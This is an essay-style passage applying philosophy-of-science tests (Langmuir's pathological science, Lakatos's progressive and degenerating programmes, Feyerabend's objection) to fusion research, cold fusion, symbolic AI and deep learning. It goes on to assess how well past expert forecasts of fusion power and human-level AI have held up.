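The chemist Irving Langmuir, a Nobel prize winner who worked at General Electric, gave the most famous list in a talk in 1953. He was describing honest scientists who fool themselves, and he called the result "pathological science". His textbook case was N-rays, a kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903. Observers detected the rays by judging faint changes in brightness, and went on seeing them after a visitor had secretly removed an essential part of the apparatus. Langmuir's symptoms were roughly these:

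1. A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and making the cause stronger hardly changes it.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that go against experience.
5. They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
6. Their supporters grow to about half of those with an opinion, then dwindle to almost none.

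Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, adds what he considers the most important sign, that the researchers avoid any experiment that could prove them wrong. Rousseau had helped discredit polywater, a supposed new form of water that Soviet chemists condensed in fine glass tubes in the 1960s. When he found impurities in his samples, supporters replied that their own samples were clean.

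The main evidence for polywater was the pattern of infrared light it absorbed, which its proponents attributed to vibrating hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, so polywater made from it should have absorbed a different pattern. Rousseau made some and found the same pattern. After a game of handball, he wrung out his T-shirt and tested the sweat, which closely matched polywater. Nearly all research on polywater stopped after he published this.

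### Judging three cases at the time

Rousseau also diagnosed cold fusion as pathological science, but he did so in 1992, when the outcome was already known. Langmuir's sixth symptom, a decline in support, cannot help a funder in advance because it is visible only after it happens. A fairer test of the lists uses only what an outsider could have known at the time.

Neural networks make a useful third case beside tokamaks and cold fusion. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal connections, and they are the basis of today's leading AI systems. In 2010, however, most AI researchers preferred other methods. The table applies five warning signs drawn from the lists:

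| Warning sign | Tokamaks, late 1968 | Cold fusion, April 1989 | Neural networks, about 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect close to the limit of detection | No | Neutrons yes, largest heat claims no | No |
| Conflict with accepted ideas | Some: the plasma kept its energy longer than a common formula predicted | Severe: far too few neutrons for the heat | Some: most experts trusted methods with clearer mathematics |
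| Excuses for failures | Yes: impurities from the chamber wall | Yes: too little deuterium in the palladium | Yes: too little data and computing power |
| Outsiders have not repeated the result | Yes: no Western laboratory had | Unclear: early reports conflicted | No: many groups used the same test data |
| Avoidance of a decisive test | No: Artsimovich invited a rival team | Probably: no ordinary-water control | No: anyone could compare scores |

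Two of the signs apply to all three cases, because any important new result is likely to conflict with some accepted idea, and every difficult project has failures to explain. "We need more computing power" must have sounded as convenient in 2010 as "the palladium needs more time" did in 1989. The difference was that anyone could buy more computing power and see whether it helped. In 2010, a group in Switzerland trained large networks on fast graphics chips, using a training method from the 1980s, and its best network misread only 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits in a standard test. Soviet physicists had also acted on their excuse, by putting cleaner metal linings in their tokamaks.

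Replication was a misleading sign. By mid-April 1989 Texas A&M had announced a confirmation of cold fusion, whereas the T-3 tokamak's results at first had no confirmation from the West. A funder who relied on replication alone would have preferred cold fusion to the tokamak. Langmuir's second symptom, a barely detectable effect, was little better as a guide, because Fleischmann and Pons had reported up to 111 per cent excess heat.

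The best sign of science was openness to a test that the claim could fail. Artsimovich let a rival laboratory measure his plasma with its own laser. Neural network researchers published scores on images that anyone could download. Rousseau points out that Fleischmann and Pons had examined only cells with heavy water, though ordinary water was the obvious control. They also withdrew their paper when Nature asked for more details. In April, haste could still have explained both decisions. The signs of pseudoscience grew clearer later, when Pons told the physicists who had found no fusion products in his laboratory that they should have searched harder.

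The cases also differed in how severely they conflicted with accepted ideas, but only someone who knew nuclear physics could judge this, as Hansson would expect. With only three cases, chosen because we know how they turned out, we cannot tell how often openness would mislead a funder. A project can also welcome decisive tests and still fail to produce a useful machine. Tokamak researchers welcomed such tests in 1968, but no tokamak has yet powered a town.

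### The charge that AGI is a myth

Critics of AGI often examine the people who promote it rather than experiments. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that AGI is a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the interests of those trying to build it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, has said he has no one-sentence definition, and OpenAI's former chief scientist used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office.

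Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI help powerful people escape responsibility for present problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said we need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Such promises also helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. Hanna and Bender advise asking which social or political problems a promoter of AGI wants to cover up.

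That question is useful for judging a law or a public subsidy, but the answer does not show whether anyone can build AGI. By Laudan's standard, only the evidence for the claim matters. The US government funds the National Ignition Facility mainly to maintain its nuclear weapons, but this motive does not affect how much energy a pellet releases. Motives do matter when a funder has to take someone's word. If a company stands to gain billions from a claim and keeps its data private, the funder should give its statements little weight, though this does not show that the claim is false.

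The complaint about vagueness is fair to many companies' statements, but not to the ten-part test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is specific. Hanna and Bender are less convincing when they describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words and treat autonomous science as an empty promise. In October 2026, more than a year after their article, an AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Their doubts that AI can solve social problems are more convincing. California's governor has suggested that AI could solve homelessness, but a city short of homes also needs land, money and permission to build.

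### String theory and reasons to keep working

Physicists have had a similar quarrel about string theory, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings. The theory might unite gravity with the other three known forces, a long-standing aim of physics. But a direct test would need energies far beyond those of any existing accelerator. The theory also has about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, and nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe. Even so, it became one of the largest fields in theoretical physics.

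The physicist Lee Smolin attributes physicists' commitment to string theory to groupthink and career pressure, and even compares the theory with intelligent design, a form of creationism. The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks string theorists have developed legitimate ways of assessing a theory without experiments. Cabrera argues in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that both confuse support for a theory with reasons to work on it. Physicists can reasonably spend years on string theory because of what it might unify, even if they have no good evidence that it is true. If that is what they are doing, they are still following the existing scientific method.

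String theory's history supports Cabrera. Physicists first developed it to explain the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and it failed to do so. In 1974 they found that it might describe gravity instead. Anyone who judged it only by how well it explained the nuclear force would have told them to stop too early.

Cabrera's distinction does not answer every criticism. Dawid reports that many string theorists have remarkably strong trust in the theory, and Smolin can fairly ask them for evidence. He also wants physicists to develop testable theories, including one of his own. That is a dispute about how to divide people and money. The thousandth physicist to join string theory may well add less than the first to join a neglected rival, and Peirce's economics suits such questions better than any definition of pseudoscience does.

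Many arguments about AGI confuse whether research toward it is worth doing with whether AGI is likely enough to rely on. A funder who thinks AGI is unlikely this century can still have good reason to pay for research on how machines form lasting memories, because the results would be useful anyway. A government that relaxed its climate policy because it expected AGI to solve the problem would need much stronger evidence, because it would be relying on that expectation being true.

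## Lakatos's test: does the programme predict new facts?

A funder who has backed a line of research for ten years will usually have seen some failures. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, proposed judging how researchers respond to such failures over time. He appraised research programmes rather than single theories, which Popper had appraised. A research programme is a series of theories that share the same core commitments.

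### Core, belt and heuristics

A programme's hard core is the set of commitments its researchers will not give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. On their own, these laws imply almost nothing an astronomer could check. To predict where Mars will be tonight, she also has to assume the positions and masses of the Sun and planets, how the air bends light, and that no unknown body is pulling on Mars. These extra assumptions are the protective belt. If Mars turns up in the wrong place, it follows only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, and she changes the assumptions rather than the laws.

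Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a plan, often in place from the start, for making the belt more realistic. In his main paper on the subject, from 1970, Lakatos describes how Newton worked through such a plan. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. He knew this was wrong, because by his own third law the planet must also pull the sun. So he let both move around their common centre of gravity, then added more planets, gave them size, let them spin, and finally let them pull on each other. He didn't need new observations to know that the early versions were false. Researchers with a plan like this can reasonably set aside many results that don't fit for a while.

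Lakatos put conditions on these changes so that people could not use them to defend anything they liked. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts some fact that the old one did not. It is empirically progressive if observers then confirm at least some of the new predictions. A programme is degenerating if its changes only accommodate facts that researchers already knew, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos wanted a new prediction at every step but was satisfied if observers confirmed one occasionally.

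### Halley's comet and Mercury's orbit

Lakatos's favourite example was the comet of 1682. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out that it moved in a long ellipse and would return around the end of 1758. Nobody else had a reason to expect it. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) explained that most people then took comets for warnings from God, and that Kepler had thought they moved in straight lines. The comet reappeared in December 1758, after Newton and Halley had both died.

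Lakatos told his listeners that Halley had calculated the return of his comet to the minute, but Halley gave only a rough date. In November 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March. This history suits Lakatos's method better than his own version does, because Clairaut sharpened a vague prediction by making the kind of change to the protective belt that Newton had planned.

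At first Lakatos counted a predicted fact as novel only if nobody already knew it. That rule gave general relativity no credit for explaining a shift in Mercury's orbit, which physicists regard as one of the theory's great successes. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein used general relativity to explain the extra shift in 1915.

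Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed that a fact people already know can count as novel if no rival programme predicts it and nobody devised the hard core to explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos accepted this amendment in his last paper, which he wrote with Zahar. The second condition is there because a theory built around a fact will match it whether or not the theory is true.

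To apply the amendment, a judge has to know how the theorist worked, which is not always clear. Einstein was mainly trying to solve other problems, but in 1913 he tested an earlier version of his theory on Mercury's orbit and got the wrong answer. People who judge AI systems have a similar difficulty when they do not know what was in the training data.

### Bohr's atom

In 1913 physicists pictured the atom as a tiny nucleus with electrons circling it. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, a circling electron should constantly give off light, lose energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once. Niels Bohr assumed that an electron in certain orbits gives off no light, and that it gives off light only when it drops from one orbit to another. He kept the ordinary laws of mechanics for the orbits. His programme therefore contradicted a thoroughly tested theory that he still relied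 on elsewhere, and he had no plan for removing the contradiction.

For hydrogen, his assumptions gave the wavelengths of light, λ, as

1/λ = R(1/n² − 1/m²)

where R is a constant and the whole numbers n and m label the lower and higher orbits. Physicists already knew a series of lines with n = 2 and another with n = 3. Bohr's theory implied further series, and experimenters found the one with n = 4 in 1922 and the one with n = 5 in 1924.

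The programme also turned an apparent refutation into a success. The British astronomer Alfred Fowler had used a tube of hydrogen and helium to produce lines that did not fit the formula, and he attributed them to hydrogen. Bohr replied that they came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. He predicted that the lines would also appear in a tube with helium but no hydrogen, and an experiment that year confirmed this. Fowler then objected that the wavelengths were slightly off. According to Bohr, the constant R for this kind of helium should be exactly 4 times its value for hydrogen, but Fowler measured a ratio of 4.0016.

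Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, although it and the electron really circle their common centre of gravity. To correct for this, he divided each constant by 1 + m/M, where m is now the mass of the electron and M the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus 7,294 times, so the ratio becomes

4 × (1 + 1/1,836) ÷ (1 + 1/7,294) ≈ 4.0016

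Both replies protected the programme's core, as an excuse would, but each also committed Bohr to a result that an opponent could check. Fowler soon joined the programme.

By the early 1920s the replies to failed predictions had become worse. Bohr's theory gave a formula for the light from simple molecules that contained the term m², and measurements contradicted it. His followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), which fitted the data but could not be derived from the theory. More such patches followed. From 1924 physicists developed a rival programme, wave mechanics, from which they could derive both Bohr's rules and the patched formula. They also used it to predict that electrons would spread out and interfere like light waves, which experimenters confirmed in 1927.

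A reviewer who insisted on consistent foundations would have rejected Bohr's model of the atom in 1913. Lakatos thought researchers could set a contradiction aside while the programme kept producing new facts, but had to remove it eventually because inconsistent claims cannot all be true.

### From theories to machines

Investors usually back a way of building something rather than a scientific theory, so the test needs adapting. The core becomes the claim that a particular route can reach the goal, for example that tokamaks can supply affordable electricity. The belt contains the design choices, such as the magnets, the wall material and the fuel mix. A novel prediction is a performance figure, stated before the machine exists, that sceptics of the route would not expect.

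A useful forecast about a technology specifies the resources needed as well as the result, because engineers can keep spending until a machine reaches its target. This problem doesn't arise when predicting a comet's return, which doesn't depend on human effort. John Nuckolls was right that lasers could ignite a pellet of fuel but badly wrong about the energy they would need. Both predictions would have mattered to an investor.

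Zahar's amendment applies easily to technology. If engineers fit a formula to the results of twenty tokamaks, it will match those results whether or not it is any good, so the real test is whether it predicts the results of a twenty-first.

### Hot fusion and cold fusion

Tokamak physicists have made some impressive novel predictions. In 1971 theorists worked out that the pressure of the hot plasma should itself drive an electric current around the ring. A tokamak needs such a current to hold its plasma, and the usual way of driving it works only in pulses, so this "bootstrap current" could help a power station run continuously. Experimenters detected it in the 1980s.

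Forecasts of energy gain have a worse record. Princeton designed its TFTR tokamak in the 1970s to reach breakeven, a gain of 1, but it reached only 0.28. The National Ignition Facility planned to ignite its fuel by the end of September 2012, but its best shot in that campaign produced fusion energy equal to only about a thousandth of the laser energy. Its modellers have improved since then. Shortly before the December 2022 shot, they put the chance of a gain above 1 at more than 70 per cent, and the shot succeeded.

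No theorist predicted the high-confinement mode, discovered in 1982, so by Lakatos's rules it doesn't count in the theory's favour. A funder should still give it some weight, because keeping a plasma hot for longer is progress towards a reactor even if no one understands why it happens. But a team that cannot explain the effect has less reason to expect it in a new machine.

The best prediction still to be tested concerns SPARC, the tokamak under construction in Massachusetts. In 2020 its designers published an expected gain of about 11, and said it should exceed 2 even if the plasma held its energy 30 per cent less well than they expected. No tokamak has yet reached 1. A gain close to 11 would be strong evidence for the physics behind the route, but much weaker evidence that the power will be affordable, because no machine has tested any forecast of what the electricity will cost.

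Cold fusion's supporters also changed their protective belt, and two of the changes were theoretically progressive. The supporters predicted that the cells would make helium-4 in proportion to the heat, and that cells with enough deuterium in their palladium would get hot. Independent laboratories have not convincingly confirmed either prediction, so the programme is degenerating by Lakatos's test. Reaching this verdict took many years of results, but physicists in 1989 could compare the heat with the neutrons in an afternoon.

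### Symbolic AI

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers tried to create intelligence by writing explicit rules for handling symbols. One of their striking early successes was the program SHRDLU, which by 1970 could follow typed orders to move blocks in a simulated world and answer questions about what it had done. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years late, mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second.

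The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people rely on skills, and on a sense of what matters in a situation, that they cannot state as rules. In the 1992 edition of his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme in Lakatos's sense. Researchers had done well in a narrow area and expected to extend their methods, but they kept failing on problems that required ordinary common sense.

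The record supports Dreyfus. People who tried to extend SHRDLU's methods beyond blocks had to write new rules by hand for every new subject, and those rules gave them no new predictions about the next one. But his verdict applied only to symbolic methods, one route to the goal. He was hardly more hopeful about neural networks. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that the revived interest in them might merely be giving them their "deserved chance to fail". Symbolic methods also remain useful, for example in the Lean checker that verifies today's AI proofs.

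### Deep learning's forecasts

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is based on the claim that they keep improving as developers give them more connections, more data and more computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind turned this into a formula for language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable strengths of the network's connections, and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited text. From more than 400 training runs, the team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

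DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion pieces of text. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Most of the avoidable loss came from too little text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text would need about the same computing and should do better:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

This was a novel prediction in Lakatos's sense, because a rival formula published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 implied that most extra computing should go into larger models. The DeepMind team trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, which scored about 67.5 per cent on a test of 57 subjects, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the published constants, but their corrected formula still supported a similar balance between model size and the amount of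 training text.

OpenAI made an even bolder forecast for GPT-4. Soon after training began, the team predicted the model's final loss on computer code kept out of the training data. They used a similar curve, fitted to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. The prediction closely matched the final loss. It met almost every standard Lakatos could have set, since it specified the figure and the resources in advance and was tested on unseen data. But OpenAI published the forecast only in March 2023, together with the result, so outsiders have to trust the company about the timing.

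Forecasting a model's loss is not enough to forecast its abilities. Loss is an average over all text, including the easy parts, so two models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly at arithmetic. Small gains in accuracy per step can also cause sudden jumps in success on long tasks. If a proof needs 20 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete about 1 proof in 100. At 95 per cent it will complete about 36 in 100, and at 99 per cent about 82.

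The GPT-4 team also tried to forecast abilities. They predicted fairly well how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, though they left out the 15 hardest. On another task, the model had to judge whether a bet had been wise without being misled by how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Later models widened the gap between loss and ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It solved 74 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, an earlier model. The loss formula does not cover this kind of training. Forecasts based on trends in ability have also been too low. In early 2025 the best system had a time horizon of about an hour. If the horizon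 had kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR's researchers had found, it would have been a little over three hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its estimated range was above five.

Deep learning is clearly a progressive programme if its core claim is that more computing and data make networks better predictors. The evidence that this route leads to AGI is less direct, because nobody knows what loss an AGI would have. Abilities that nobody forecast bring AGI closer, as the high-confinement mode in tokamaks brought fusion power closer, but they do not show that anyone can predict the remaining distance.

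The same networks also belong to a separate programme in brain science. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) call the use of these networks as brain models highly progressive. Critics argue that the brain must work differently, because changes to an image too small for a person to notice can fool a network. Doerig and colleagues treat this as a clue that the models lack a mechanism, and adding one would change the belt. They are judging their own field, and even if they are right, an AI investor can learn little from their verdict, because a network could be a poor model of the brain and still be a good route to AGI.

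### Do shifting definitions mean AGI is degenerating?

Some critics use Lakatos's test to argue that the pursuit of AGI is degenerating, citing mainly the changes in how AGI is defined. As they tell it, AGI once meant passing for a human in conversation. When chatbots managed that but still reasoned badly, researchers redefined AGI in terms of levels of performance, then economic value, and finally, with Chen and colleagues in 2026, in a way that existing systems already satisfy. On this view, the definitions are the protective belt, and supporters loosen them after each disappointment.

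OpenAI's economic definition dates from 2018, before the disappointments that critics say it was meant to excuse. The ten-part test of Hendrycks and colleagues came later, in October 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short of it. These definitions also come from people who disagree with one another, so they are hardly successive versions of one theory. The critics also relied on scores of about 1 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-6 Astra has since nearly solved that test's successor.

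The critics have a point about individual forecasters. Someone who predicted in 2020 that AGI would arrive by 2026, and who now calls an ordinary chatbot AGI, has hidden a possible failure by changing the definition. A funder can prevent this by writing the definition down with the forecast. But developers still reached figures they had predicted, even though the meaning of "AGI" changed.

### The sceptics' predictions

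The same test applies to people who think current methods lack something essential to intelligence. That belief is the core of their programme, and they draw a novel prediction from it when they name a task that systems built with these methods will not be able to do.

Several of these predictions have failed. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about situations like this. Landgrebe and Smith's claim about the data needed for conversation has also failed.

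How sceptics respond to a failed prediction matters more than the failure. Hofstadter said in 2023 that recent progress had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. A sceptic may instead keep the core claim and explain why the task was a bad test. That is legitimate if the sceptic then names another task and predicts that the next systems will fail it. A sceptic who only explains each success after it happens is defending a degenerating position too.

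Sceptics have also been right about some things. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues warned that readers would put too much trust in fluent text from systems with no understanding of it, and chatbots still state falsehoods confidently. The gap between METR's tasks and office work gives some support to those who expected test scores to overstate what AI could do in ordinary jobs. A list of sceptics' famous mistakes also doesn't show how often they are wrong, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Optimists have made forecasts that look just as bad, including Simon and Newell's.

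### How long should anyone wait?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that a time limit on Lakatos's test will make people abandon programmes that would have recovered, but that the test gives no guidance without one. A supporter can always ask, "why not wait a bit longer?" (quoted in Branahl, 2024, *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*).

One of Lakatos's own examples shows how long a recovery can take. In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers, with hydrogen as 1. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, and in 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas declared the idea baseless after careful measurements. Others kept blaming impure samples. They were in a way right, because natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which chemists could not separate. Physicists discovered this in the early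 twentieth century, by which time a 50-year limit would have ended the programme.

Lakatos tried to avoid the problem by separating appraisal from advice. He said a philosopher can judge a programme's record so far but should not tell scientists or grant-giving agencies what to do about it. In his radio talk he allowed that a scientist may honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as the record is public. Feyerabend replied that this was like a state whose police may call people criminals but never arrest them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article finds no developed answer in Lakatos's letters and considers the problem still open. Lakatos was also inconsistent, since in 1971 he had written that research foundations should refuse money to people who stick to degenerating programmes.

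Even a clear verdict may not settle whether to continue a programme. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (Johansson and Matsubara, 2009) applies the test to string theory. String theorists had hoped to derive the constants of nature but found an enormous number of possible values, and some then proposed many universes with different constants. Johansson and Matsubara call the programme degenerating. But they read Lakatos's rule as being to replace a degenerating programme with a progressive one. String theory had no progressive rival, so they could not recommend that physicists stop working on it.

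The verdict can also be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, compared two explanations of why groups differ in average IQ, and judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with the hereditarian one. In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn reported that scores in 14 countries had risen by between 5 and 25 points in a single generation. Genes could not have changed that fast, so people's surroundings must be able to shift scores by that much. Flynn's finding did not by itself explain every difference between groups, but it put the environmental programme ahead. Lakatos's method allows for such recoveries, but anyone who had stopped funding environmental research because of Urbach's verdict would still have made a bad mistake.

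Branahl thinks part of the trouble is that Lakatos offered only two verdicts, and adds a third, the stagnant programme. A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions:

- its researchers have gone without empirical success for longer than their field considers normal
- no rival is doing better
- the obstacle is outside their control, such as the limits of present technology or money
- the question is too important to drop

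Stagnation is a neutral verdict, because there are no new results by which to judge the programme.

Branahl had fundamental physics in mind, but the idea partly fits tokamak research after 1997, when researchers were waiting for a larger machine, although strictly the later success of laser fusion breaks the second condition. Branahl doesn't say how many years a programme may wait, and concedes, "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins." He also says that pseudoscience can never qualify, but every failing team can blame a lack of money. A funder can check this excuse by asking the team which experiment would end the wait and what result they expect. ITER's designers can name the machine and a gain of 10. Supporters of cold fusion have no comparable machine with an agreed output.

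### What the test offers a funder

Feyerabend's dilemma is most serious for someone who wants a final verdict on a programme. A funder only has to decide what to do with its own money for the next few years. It can stop paying without claiming that the idea has failed, and if there are other funders, the work can continue. A few chemists with good balances could keep working on Prout's idea, but a tokamak the size of ITER needs government funding. The last large funder of such a project would end it by leaving, and so should demand much stronger evidence first.

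Before the work starts, the funder can ask the team to write down the performance it expects, the resources it will use and how to measure the result. The team should also say which assumption it would doubt first if the prediction turned out wrong, which makes a later excuse easier to judge. Soviet physicists who blamed impurities from the chamber wall fitted cleaner linings and measured again, much as Bohr's explanation of Fowler's lines led to a new experiment. A team that blames something it cannot measure or change gives the funder no reason to expect a better result next time.

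The funder should keep the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones, because companies mostly advertise their successes. It should also ask whether a rival would have predicted the same figure. Almost anyone would expect a larger laser to release more fusion energy, so the funder would learn little from a modest increase about which design to back. For AI, an outside body could hold the forecasts until the results are known. If OpenAI had given such a body its forecast of GPT-4's loss before training ended, nobody would have to take the company's word for when it made the prediction.

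## What expert forecasts are worth

OpenAI could check its forecast of GPT-4's loss within months, while a forecast of the year when fusion power or AGI will arrive may take decades to check. But experts have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and many of the dates have passed, so a funder can see how the earlier ones turned out.

### How far away fusion has been

According to an old joke, fusion power is 30 years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, set out to test it. They collected 45 statements from 1985 to 2022 about how long fusion would take. Some meant a demonstration plant, the first to send power to the grid, and others meant a commercial plant. For the demonstration plant, the curve they fitted gives the waits below. The last column adds each wait to the year of the forecast, counting back from 2022:

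| Year of forecast | Years to go | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating, but the implied dates are less encouraging. When a project is on schedule, the expected wait shrinks by ten years every decade, and this happened only in the last decade. A straight line fitted to all the data shows the wait shrinking by 2.5 years per decade, so the expected date moved back by 7.5 years per decade. Even the small decline in the wait was not statistically significant.

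The data are also weak. Takeda and colleagues counted quotations of the joke as forecasts, reasoning that a writer who repeats a number probably agrees with it. A 2011 book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away therefore counts as a forecast of 50 years. Roughly a quarter of the entries are quotations like this. Their figure is usually 50 years up to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018, so some of the apparent progress towards a commercial plant only reflects changes in the joke. Takeda also has an interest in the answer, since Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?* lists him as chief strategist of a Japanese fusion start-up.

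In *Fusion power's future* (2022), Turchi, a physicist with 60 years in the field, recalls that the reactor was promised in 10 years when the research was 10 years old, in 20 years when it was 20, and so on. This is one person's memory, but it fits the increase in predicted waits during the 1990s.

Some of the individual forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 one writer thought commercial fusion electricity was probably 10 years away, which would have been this year. A more cautious American committee wrote in 1989 that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably after 2030, and that forecast may still be right.

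### A timetable with a price

Few of these forecasts mentioned money. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) did. It set out five levels of effort, called "Logics", and gave each a date for a demonstration reactor. The costs run from 1978 until the reactor starts, in 1978 dollars:

| Logic | Effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
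|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

No demonstration reactor ran in 1998, but the United States had not paid for one. The 1976 estimate for the whole programme, including earlier spending, was about $36 billion in 1990 dollars. By 1990 the country had spent about $11 billion. Officials then proposed a reactor for about 2020 and asked for around $600 million a year. But Congress cut the fusion budget by 40 per cent in the 1996 financial year and told the programme to put more emphasis on basic science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

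The 1976 forecast's date of 1998 was conditional on continued funding. That funding did not continue, so missing the date did not show whether the forecast was right or wrong, and it would be unfair to list it among fusion's broken promises.

Lack of funding does not explain why the funded parts of the plan also fell short. The TFTR tokamak was due to start in mid-1981 but started in December 1982, and it missed its breakeven target. The National Ignition Facility and ITER, both funded later, have also run years late. A fully funded Logic III would probably have missed its 1998 date too, though nobody can know by how much.

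The planners had allowed for some of this. With Logic III's funding, their optimistic date for a tokamak was 1995 and their pessimistic date was 2005. If the results were poor by 1979, they planned to reassess the tokamak in 1982, and they gave no completion date for that case.

Lack of money is partly a result of how the work is going, because funders pay more readily for a programme that meets its targets. It is a stronger excuse for a missed date when the team said in advance how much it would need, as the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration did, because a team that names the sum only afterwards could explain away any failure.

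### Rutherford's moonshine

Experts have also dismissed goals that were later achieved. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor, and in 1951 a reactor in Idaho produced electricity.

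Rutherford had a good argument. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each hit released about 17 MeV, many times the energy of the proton, but nearly all the protons missed, so the beam used far more energy than the reactions released. ZETA's beam-like fusion had the same problem in 1958.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper and thought of a way around its argument. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, the reaction could spread without a beam. Szilard did not know which element would do this, and chemists in Berlin did not split uranium until December 1938.

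Rutherford was right that the route he knew would not yield useful power from atoms, but he wrongly concluded that no route would. The physicists who rejected cold fusion in 1989 had measured what every known kind of deuterium fusion leaves behind, so their objection applied to all of them. When an expert calls a goal impossible, a funder should ask which routes the argument rules out.

### Old predictions about AI

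In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were about 15 to 25 years away, whether the prediction was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. They also reported that experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and many writers have since cited this as proof that expertise is useless for predicting AI.

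Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, later found that this second result came from a misread spreadsheet. The data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. One of the options was "expert authority", and 62 predictions had that label, the same number they had attributed to experts. An AI researcher who argued from a mathematical model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

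The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years did not depend on that column, so it still holds. But the collection consists largely of public statements, and someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to publish than someone who expects it in 200. We also can't infer from the cluster that the next such prediction will fail. Someone who predicted in 2012 that AI was 15 to 25 years away meant 2027 to 2037, and may well be right.

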